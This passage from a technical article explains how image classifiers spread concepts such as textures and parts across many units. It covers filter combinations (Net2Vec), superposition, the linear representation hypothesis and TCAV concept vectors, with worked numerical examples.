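| Part | Best single filter | Best cluster | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
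| Car: wheel | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Car: windshield | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Car: rear window | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Car: headlight | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Car: rear light | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Car: front | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Car: side | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Mean for cars | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Mean for motorbikes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The gain from clusters differs greatly between parts. One filter already detects car wheels well, and the best cluster adds little. For rear lights, the best cluster nearly doubles the single filter's score, but for rear windows it does slightly worse. The linear classifier in the last column also combines filters, with a learned weight for each of the 512. Its score of 0.76 for headlights shows that the layer contains a much better direction for them than clustering found.

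The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because Wang and colleagues restricted each set of clusters to one kind of vehicle, while the filters are shared across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But choosing the best filter from 512 candidates and the best cluster from only 176 favours the filters. With 64 clusters, the mean for cars was still 0.40, slightly above the filters' 0.38. The clusters' advantage grew when the vehicles were labelled more densely. Over 35 car parts, defined partly by the angle of view, the mean was 0.53 for clusters and 0.36 for filters.

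Clusters also looked more uniform than single filters. Wang and colleagues call a cluster or filter visually tight if the image patches that match it look alike, and they estimated by eye that about 70% of clusters and 30% of filters were tight. This estimate is rough, so it deserves less weight than the detection scores. The clusters also did not correspond neatly to parts. One cluster covered both side windows and front windows, which look similar in a small patch, and some clusters from photographs of aeroplanes matched the sky. Most parts had several clusters, typically for different regions of the part.

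In *Do Semantic Parts Emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested how many labelled parts have a detector inside a network. They tried single filters and combinations of filters chosen by a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines the best candidates so far. They found detectors for only 34 of 105 parts. Combining filters therefore has limits, at least for the parts and layers they tested, and a network may not distinguish every part that people name.

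### Learned weights for all of Broden

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the comparison from vehicle parts to the whole range of Broden concepts. They kept the thresholds $T_k$ from Network Dissection and learned one weight $w_k$ for every filter in a layer. The predicted region for a concept in image $x$ is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\Big)$$

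Here $A_k(x)$ is the feature map of filter $k$. The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ is 1 where the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted region if the result is above ½, which happens when the weights of the active filters add up to more than 0.

Suppose the weights for "wheel" are 2 for a filter that responds to round outlines and −3 for one that responds to faces. A position where only the first filter is active has a total of 2 and counts as part of a wheel, but a position where both are active has a total of −1 and does not. A combination of filters can therefore use evidence against a concept, which a single filter can't do.

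Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and tested them on another, on two tasks. For segmentation, they scored the overlap between the predicted and labelled regions. For classification, they used each filter's average response to predict whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter in AlexNet.

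| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

In conv5, the best single filter did better than the combination for the remaining 24.3% of concepts in segmentation. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, too few to fit 256 weights reliably, or covered less than 1% of the image on average, which is hard to outline on conv5's coarse grid. These results are therefore weak evidence that the concepts have a local code. Scarce data also explains most failures in classification. Of 133 concepts for which the combination lost in conv5, 103 appeared in at most 20 images. Still, the combination's share of wins in segmentation falls steadily with depth, which would also happen if codes became more local in deeper layers.

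Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of conv5 filters they used. Segmentation scores peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The scores for parts and materials dropped when more filters were available, although extra filters can't remove information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable learning, since parts are small and hard to outline. The peak at 8 therefore shouldn't be read as the number of filters that carry a part. In classification, scores for most categories stopped improving by about 50 filters.

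In many images of a dog, the best single "dog" filter also never exceeded its threshold, so its overlap with the dog was zero, which the totals don't show. When Fong and Vedaldi selected images from across the whole range of scores, the combination of filters outlined dogs and aeroplanes sensibly in most of them, while the single filter did so only near the top of the range.

Single-filter scores are still informative. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, filters that overlapped well with the concept on their own also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. The groups therefore rely largely on units that Network Dissection would also pick out. This is consistent with the geometry of the rotation test, where each of five units that share "striped" matches stripes better than a random axis does.

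### One unit, several concepts

In a distributed code, one unit also helps represent several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi expect this because a layer usually has far fewer filters than the network has concepts to represent, which is the condition for superposition. They found that filter 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The three animals share a body shape, so this filter might still fit a single name, such as "animal torso", but other units do not.

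In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) examined a unit in Inception V3 that responds strongly to both apples and sports scenes. It is unit 35 in a late layer of 2,048 units. They took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and compared the layer's full activation vectors for those images, averaged over all positions. The images fell into three groups: apples, sports scenes, and three pictures with a net-like pattern. They discarded outliers and groups with fewer than five images, which removed the nets. They then averaged the activation vectors within each remaining group and scaled the result to length 1, which gave one direction for apples and one for sports scenes.

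Both directions give unit 35 a large weight, but the weights of other units differ considerably and distinguish the two concepts, as in the earlier three-unit example. O'Mahony and colleagues searched the dataset for the images with the largest projection on each direction and found apples for one and sports scenes for the other. They also generated images that maximise each projection. The apple direction produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports direction produced large green areas like playing fields. The image generated for unit 35 alone was not recognisable.

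Unit 5 responds to a similar mixture of vans and peacocks, and unit 27 responds to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Most of the units examined in this layer were polysemantic to some degree, though unit 16 responded only to elliptical shapes and yielded a single direction.

The number of concepts the method finds in a unit depends partly on its distance threshold for grouping images. For Unit 1, which responds to underwater scenes, a low threshold separates scuba divers from general scenes such as coral, and a higher one merges them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) had met the same difficulty in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, where they grouped the images that activate a unit in an AlexNet-like network and generated a picture for each group. The output unit for "grocery store" responds to both rows of produce and storefronts, which look nothing alike but belong to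 one class. They found such variety in every layer, and more in higher layers. Different groups of images therefore don't prove that a unit mixes unrelated concepts, though apples and sports scenes make a convincing case because no familiar concept covers both.

O'Mahony and colleagues derived the apple and sports directions from the images that unit 35 responded to most strongly, so images with weaker responses might show further patterns. They also averaged over whole images, so the sports direction may combine grass, players and a ball. The experiment separates two kinds of scene but doesn't isolate a texture or a part.

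### How the code differs between textures, parts and objects

For parts, the evidence suggests that small groups of units usually carry the information. In VGG-16, a single filter comes close to encoding car wheels on its own, with the best one scoring 0.86, while rear lights and car fronts depend much more on joint activity. Wheels may be easy for a single filter because they look alike on most cars and have a simple, round outline. Objects vary as much as parts do. Reaching half of the full performance takes one filter for people and 25 for sofas, probably partly because objects differ in how many parts and views they have.

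It is harder to tell whether single units or groups of units carry textures. Zhou and colleagues asked online workers to describe the units of an AlexNet trained on places and then had others check the descriptions. The table shows how many units had a confirmed description for each kind of concept.

| Layer | Units in the layer | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
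| conv2 | 256 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| conv4 | 384 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| conv5 | 256 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

People thus recognised textures in the strongest responses of many single units, especially in the middle layers. But they saw only those responses, so their judgments don't show how reliably the units detect the textures elsewhere. In conv5, workers accepted 39% of Network Dissection's automatic labels for texture units and 75% for part units, compared with 96% and 88% of the labels that people had written. Human and automatic labels can also disagree about what a unit detects. Workers called one unit in conv4 a detector for windows, but the algorithm matched it to "chequered".

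Net2Vec offers only indirect evidence on textures. Broden has no region labels for them, so Fong and Vedaldi left them out of segmentation and tested them only by classification. In conv5, learned combinations of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 88.1% of the 1,189 concepts tested, but only 47 of the 1,189 were textures. Combinations also did better on average for textures, which suggests that textures are encoded at least partly by groups of filters. The classification test can't show whether the combination learned for "striped" picks out the striped region of an image, or how few filters would be enough to do so.

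Colours show that layer depth also matters. Workers described 36 of the 96 units in conv1 as colour detectors, but only 12 of the 256 in conv5, where Fong and Vedaldi segmented colours best with 128 filters. Even in conv1, combinations of filters outperformed single filters by up to four times on some colours.

The training task also affects which concepts single units detect and how much combining units helps. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors but few object detectors in networks trained without human labels, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. In Fong and Vedaldi's tests, combining filters improved performance five- to sixfold in such networks, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images, so the networks trained without labels appear to encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way.

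## Why can a pattern spread over many units be read as a direction?

Weighted sums of filters matched most Broden concepts at least as well as the best single filter did. Each unit in a network also computes a weighted sum of its inputs before the rectifier. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to expect networks to store information along directions, since a unit in the next layer can then pick it out in one step.

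A direction can reveal more than any single unit when many units each carry a little evidence for the same pattern, or when a few units each respond to several patterns.

### Weak evidence from many units

Suppose that stripes raise the average response of each of 100 units by 0.3 standard deviations of its noise. The noise here comes from differences between images that are unrelated to stripes, such as lighting, pose or background, because a trained classifier always responds the same way to the same image. Suppose also that this noise follows a bell curve and that half of the images are striped.

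The best rule for a single unit is a threshold halfway between its two average responses, 0.15 standard deviations from each. With bell-curve responses, this threshold classifies about 56% of the images correctly, little better than guessing.

Now add up the responses of $n$ such units. If each shifts by $\delta$, the sum shifts by $n\delta$. The variances of independent noise terms also add up, so if each unit's noise has the variance $\sigma^2$, the sum has the variance $n\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

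$$\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

The signal grows in proportion to the number of units, but the noise grows only with its square root. For 100 units the shift is 30 and the noise is 10, so the two averages are 3 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them is 1.5 standard deviations from each, and the sum classifies 93% of the images correctly. With 400 units it would classify 99.9% correctly.

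The sum of the 100 units' responses is a projection onto the direction that weights all the units equally. A search through single units would miss the stripes, since no unit is close to being a stripe detector. If the units shift by different amounts, the best weights are proportional to the shifts, with negative weights for units whose responses fall.

Independent noise is a generous assumption, because the units of a layer all take their input from the same layer below. If the noise of every pair of units has the correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum is $n\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)\rho]$, and the shift in standard deviations becomes

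$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta/\sigma}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches the ceiling $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{\rho})$, so beyond some point more units hardly help.

| Correlation between units | Accuracy with 100 units | Ceiling for any number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 68% |

Shared noise reduces accuracy because it moves all the units together, just as the stripes do. If a bright photograph raises every response, it also raises their sum, so the photograph can be mistaken for a striped one. But suppose stripes raise 50 of the units and lower the other 50. Weighting the first group by +1 and the second by −1 cancels the shared noise while keeping the signal, so accuracy is 94% even with a correlation of 0.1. This is a good reason to learn the weights from images instead of adding up the responses.

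### Six patterns in four units

Overlap is a separate problem that arises even without noise. In the following code, four units represent six patterns, each of which switches on a different pair of units. The last column gives the projection on the direction (1, 1, −1, −1).

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
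| Fur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Every unit is polysemantic. Unit 1, for example, responds to stripes, dots and fur, so its activity alone can't identify any of them. The direction identifies stripes because only stripes give a projection above 1. Each of the other five patterns has a direction built the same way, with a weight of 1 for the pattern's two units and −1 for the rest.

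The code can fail when two patterns occur together. If their responses add up, 12 of the 15 possible pairs still have their own code, such as 2110 for stripes with dots. But stripes with beak, dots with window, and fur with wheel all give 1111, so no decoder can tell these three pairs apart. The projection for stripes is 0 on this code, so it misses the stripes in an image that also contains a beak. If the units could only be on or off, the other 12 pairs would become ambiguous too. For example, stripes with dots, stripes with wheel, and dots with wheel would all give 1110.

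*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a general condition that explains the collision. Suppose at most $k$ patterns occur at once. If two different sets of patterns produce the same activation vector, subtracting one set from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that cancels to zero. If no such combination exists, the activation vector identifies which patterns occurred. In the four-unit code, stripes plus beak minus dots minus window is zero. This combination uses four directions, so the code fails at $k = 2$.

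Choosing the six directions so that any four are linearly independent would avoid this, and a layer of four units allows such a choice. But three patterns at once would require six independent directions, and four units allow at most four.

### Near-orthogonal directions and interference

Superposition extends this arrangement to layers with hundreds or thousands of units. A layer of $n$ units can have at most $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $n$.

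The price is interference. Suppose pattern $j$ has strength $z_j$ and is stored along the direction $a_j$, which has length 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out what happens when one projects the activation vector on $a_i$ to read pattern $i$:

$$\hat{z}_i = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the correct answer, and each other term is an error from another active pattern. Stage 5 of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so two random directions there typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$. If 20 other patterns are active at strength 1, their errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error is typically about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.022 \approx 0.1$. A reading near 1 still clearly means the pattern is present. With 500 other patterns, the typical error is about 0.5, which makes the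 reading unreliable.

How many units are enough depends far more on the number of patterns active at once than on the number stored. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a formula for this. For 10,000 stored patterns in random directions, with 20 active at a time, about 2,300 units keep all reading errors below 0.5 with 99% probability. Doubling the number of active patterns doubles this number, while doubling the number stored adds only about 110 units.

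This guarantee still allows some combinations of patterns whose errors all point the same way. Garg and colleagues' construction would need about 74,000 units in the same example to rule out every such combination. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of units any linear reader needs grows almost as the square of the number of active patterns.

A nonlinear decoder can do better. One method from compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, finds the combination of patterns with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation vector. For suitable directions, this method can recover any $k$ active patterns out of $m$ exactly from a number of units proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) note in *From superposition to sparse codes* that this theory assumes the directions are known.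 For a trained network, an analyst has to learn them too, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

### When a small network chooses superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see when superposition is useful. The artificial inputs had several features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Each network compressed the features $x$ into fewer units, $h = Wx$, and then computed a reconstruction, $x' = \text{relu}(W^\top h + b)$.

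With two units and five features of unequal importance, the network stored more features when they occurred less often. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Stripes and beak in the four-unit code also form a pair of opposite directions if we subtract ½ from every response.

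The pentagon's geometry shows how the rectifier helps. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. The rectifier sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the remaining false ones, although it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. This filtering works less well when more than one feature is active, which happens in 8% of inputs if each feature is absent 90% of the time and in 26% if each is absent 80% of the time. A network without the rectifier never stored more features than it had units, however rare the features were.

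These networks show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### Do image classifiers use superposition?

The best-known example from an image classifier is now in dispute. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs, and interpreted this as the network storing "car" across unrelated units, to be recovered later. In October 2026, coauthor Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this interpretation was wrong because no later unit reads that combination. Cammarata blames the confusing units in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in the architecture and weak analysis tools. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the units in the last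 layer were easy to interpret. A version with less capacity had units for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than units that mixed unrelated concepts.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and most of the follow-up research concerns language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found their neurons sparse and easy to describe concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

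Polysemantic units are weak evidence for superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including directions that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the units. If a layer of two units stores apples along (0.6, 0.8) and sports scenes along (0.8, −0.6), each unit helps represent both, but there are only as many patterns as units and the patterns don't interfere. Either superposition or unaligned perpendicular directions could explain the unit in Inception V3 that responds to apples and sports scenes. Either could also explain a result from Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found that in an early layer of a ResNet-50, directions from clustering matched images that looked more alike than those matched by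 single units.

Directions remain useful whichever side is right. Pooling doesn't require superposition, and a single unit is itself a direction.

### Composition and superposition

People also call a code "distributed" when it describes a thing by several properties at once. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this composition. He distinguishes it from superposition using coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989 to illustrate codes in the brain. Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, which on-off units can represent in several ways.

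| Code | Units needed | How it represents a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One unit that responds only to green squares |
| Compositional | 8 | The unit for "green" and the unit for "square" |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern over all four units |

The compositional code has a unit for each colour and each shape, so a network that has learned "green" from circles and "square" from red squares can represent a green square without having seen one. The dense code, which uses superposition without composition, represents the same 16 objects with half as many units. But its patterns are arbitrary, so most colours and shapes can't be identified by a weighted sum of the units.

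Olah explains why a layer can represent fewer properties when they combine freely. A layer of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ possible states, and $n$ properties that can occur in any combination require $2^n$ states, so $m$ units can represent at most $m$ such properties. If only one property occurs at a time, each needs just one state, so the same layer can represent up to $2^m$ properties. For example, four units can represent four properties that combine freely or 16 that never occur together.

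Images probably lie somewhere between these extremes. One patch can be striped, brown and part of a leg, but it won't show hundreds of textures and parts at once. Because some combinations never occur, the same units can represent more patterns. Another of Thorpe's codes mixes the two strategies. Units A and B together mean "green", and D and E together mean "square". The colours share units with each other, and so do the shapes, but any colour can combine with any shape.

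Composing properties by addition loses information about which property belongs to which object. In an example from Klindt and colleagues, the four properties of a blue triangle and a red square add up to the same total as those of a red triangle and a blue square. For the same reason, an activation vector averaged over a whole photograph might not distinguish a striped sofa with a dotted cushion from a dotted sofa with a striped cushion. Separate activation vectors for each image position can distinguish the two.

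### A probe can find "red" where there is no red feature

The local code has a unit for red circles, one for red squares and so on, but none for "red". If the four units for red shapes have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, the projection is 1 for every red object and 0 for everything else. A linear probe, a classifier that learns such weights from labelled examples, would therefore detect red without error. Olah warns that the code still doesn't seem to have a red feature. The probe has combined features for particular coloured shapes to make one.

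Decoding a concept from a layer doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Suppose the only later unit that takes input from that layer responds only to red circles, as part of detecting a road sign. A probe can detect "red" in the layer with perfect accuracy, but a red square has no effect on the road-sign score.

Testing whether the score changes along the probe's direction might not expose the mistake. A step in that direction raises all four red units, including the one for red circles, so the road-sign score rises and the model appears sensitive to red in general. The analyst would have to try red objects of other shapes to find out that it isn't. The same could happen with "striped" if a layer had separate units for zebra flanks, striped shirts and deckchairs.

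### The linear representation hypothesis

Reading concepts as directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a layer's activation vector for an image $x$ is, at least approximately, a sum of one direction per pattern, each multiplied by the pattern's strength:

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i$$

The strengths $z_i(x)$ may depend on the pixels in complicated ways. The hypothesis is only about how the layer combines the patterns after computing their strengths.

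Garg and colleagues separate this claim from linear accessibility, the further claim that a fixed weighted sum of the units can recover each concept's strength. The direction that stores a concept can differ from the direction used to read it. In the four-unit code, stripes are stored as (1, 1, 0, 0), but (1, 1, −1, −1) reads them without interference from dots, fur, wheels or windows. Adding the second direction to an activation vector to "add stripes" also lowers units 3 and 4, which real stripes would not do.

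Klindt and colleagues found some direct evidence that activation vectors add in image models. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and the two together, and computed a vision transformer's activations for each. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third, as it was for photographs of a dog, a cat and both. Across ten further examples, adding the vectors matched the combined image significantly better than a baseline, while adding the pixels did not. These examples use whole objects in simple scenes, so the result may not hold for textures and parts on the same object.

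Several kinds of result would count against the hypothesis:

- **Combinations that don't add up.** The vector for a striped cushion might differ greatly from what the vectors for a plain cushion and for stripes predict.
- **Directions that depend on context.** A direction learned from striped shirts might fail on zebras even though the model recognises the stripes on both.
- **Concepts that only a nonlinear reader can find.** If two units are equal for striped images (00 or 11) and unequal for others (01 or 10), then no weighted sum with a threshold can separate them.
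- **Concepts that need more than one dimension.** If a layer represents the angle of a wheel as a point on a circle, any single projection gives the same value for two different angles. Klindt and colleagues name object pose as a case where the hypothesis may hold only approximately, and researchers using sparse autoencoders had already found multi-dimensional concepts in 2024.

The hypothesis is hard to refute if the list of patterns is open-ended. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. In the example with two equal or unequal units, a defender of the hypothesis could say that the layer stores two separate kinds of striped image and that "striped" was the wrong concept. A fair test must specify the concept and the images in advance.

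Peng and colleagues derived predictions that don't require such a list. If a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed directions, then dictionaries of different sizes, or dictionaries learned from different data, should recover many of the same directions. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries learned from different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. As the hypothesis predicts, many directions don't depend on the size of the dictionary or the choice of texts, but a large share still do.

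## How is the direction for a named texture or part found and tested?

An analyst doesn't know in advance which direction in a layer, if any, represents "striped". Kim and colleagues find it by training a classifier on example images, and they call it a concept activation vector (CAV). Testing with CAVs (TCAV), which produced their concept scores in the caption experiment, then measures how often moving the layer's activations in that direction raises a class score. The classifier shows whether the layer holds information about stripes, and TCAV tests whether the zebra score responds to it.

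### From example images to a score

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activation vector for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activation vectors apart.
4. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images. This is the CAV, $v_C$.
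5. For each image of the class, compute how fast the class score changes as the activation vector moves along the CAV.
6. Count the share of these images for which the score rises.

The rate in step 5 is a directional derivative. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$, and $h_k$ computes the score for class $k$ from it, then the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

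The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score rises with each unit. With $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$, the TCAV score is

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has two units with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the classifier labels an image "striped" if $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 > 2$. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Rectifiers in the later layers make the gradient differ from one zebra photograph to the next.

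| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |

The sensitivity is positive for four of the five photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't include the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly on every image gets a TCAV score of 1. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra score. A TCAV score near 0 means that the concept usually lowers the class score, and one near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

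The choice of layer can also make the score extreme. If only averaging and a weighted sum follow the layer, as in stage 5 of ResNet-50, the gradient is the same for every image. Every concept then gets a score of exactly 0 or 1, however weak its effect.

Related textures often have overlapping directions. To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues also train classifiers to separate one concept from its relatives, for example striped images from dotted and meshed ones. Many of their results use these relative CAVs. A high score then means the class score rises as activations move towards stripes and away from the other textures.

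### Checking the direction against chance

A linear classifier can usually find a boundary even between two random sets of images, so a meaningless concept also gets a CAV. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, dividing the significance threshold by two to correct for multiple tests.

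This test removed a false result for zebras, a high TCAV score for "dotted" in one middle layer of the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

An effect can pass this test and still be tiny. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is significantly different from 0.5. All the runs also use the same concept images. If every striped photograph shows fabric, the direction may partly represent fabric, and repeating the test with new random images won't reveal the mistake.

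To see what a direction responds to, Kim and colleagues ranked new images by how closely their activation vectors align with it. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the people in the CEO photographs wore suits or ties. They also generated images that maximise the projection on a CAV, and the image for "knitted" showed a knitted pattern. An analyst has to judge both kinds of result by eye, but they can reveal that a direction represents something other than its label.

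### Zebras, dumbbells and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. For example, "striped" was important for zebras and "red" for fire engines. In GoogLeNet, stripes influenced the zebra score from earlier layers on, while a concept for people's race influenced the "ping-pong ball" score more strongly in layers closer to the output.

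The TCAV test for dumbbells used only 30 pictures of each concept, collected with an image search engine. Google researchers had already generated images of what a network associates with dumbbells, and these showed an arm holding the dumbbell. TCAV measured how much each concept mattered for the class, and "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested.

The accuracy of the classifiers gives a rough idea of where a network represents each concept. Kim and colleagues found that, on images held back from training, colours were easy to decode throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. These accuracies are lower bounds, because another classifier might extract more from the same layer. They also don't show that the network uses the concept, as with the probe that finds "red" where there is no red feature.

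The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an unrelated one.

For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade had a relatively high score, contrary to the doctors' rule. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, where this sign is more common. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the model to give the sign less weight for grade 1.

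The retina test is more informative than the zebra result, because a method that merely reproduced people's expectations would also have found that stripes matter for zebras. In the retina test, TCAV's result contradicted the expert's rule, and the network's errors were independent evidence of the same problem. However, this is one case with one doctor, and apart from the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues had no ground truth to compare their scores with.

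### How much depends on the example images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether different probe datasets lead to the same direction. They learned CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, once from ADE20k and once from Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. The concept classifiers worked well on both datasets, on average ranking an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

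Yet the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.1. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the datasets' contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels.

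Two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect ceilings, because many different cues may distinguish the images with ceilings in each dataset. But if the network stores "ceiling" along only one direction, at least one of the two is wrong. This disagreement is therefore a more serious problem for TCAV, which moves activations along the direction, than for detecting the concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks can rely on the concepts in an explanation if those concepts are harder to learn than the class. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and compared them with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes. They used average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In one explanation of "bathroom", which had a score of 43.3%, the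 five main concepts were all harder to learn:

| Concept | Adjusted average precision |
|---|---|
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

They conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but this rule may be too strict. A network could recognise a bathroom by combining unreliable signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, just as a sum over many weakly informative units can be accurate. A toilet, with a score of 39.9%, could well be part of the evidence, though a screen door, at 9.6%, is a doubtful explanation.

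Since a CAV depends on its examples, anyone who controls them can also manipulate the direction.

### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three further ways CAVs can mislead. They created Elements, a dataset of simple shapes whose colours, textures and positions they could control, so that they would know the correct answers.

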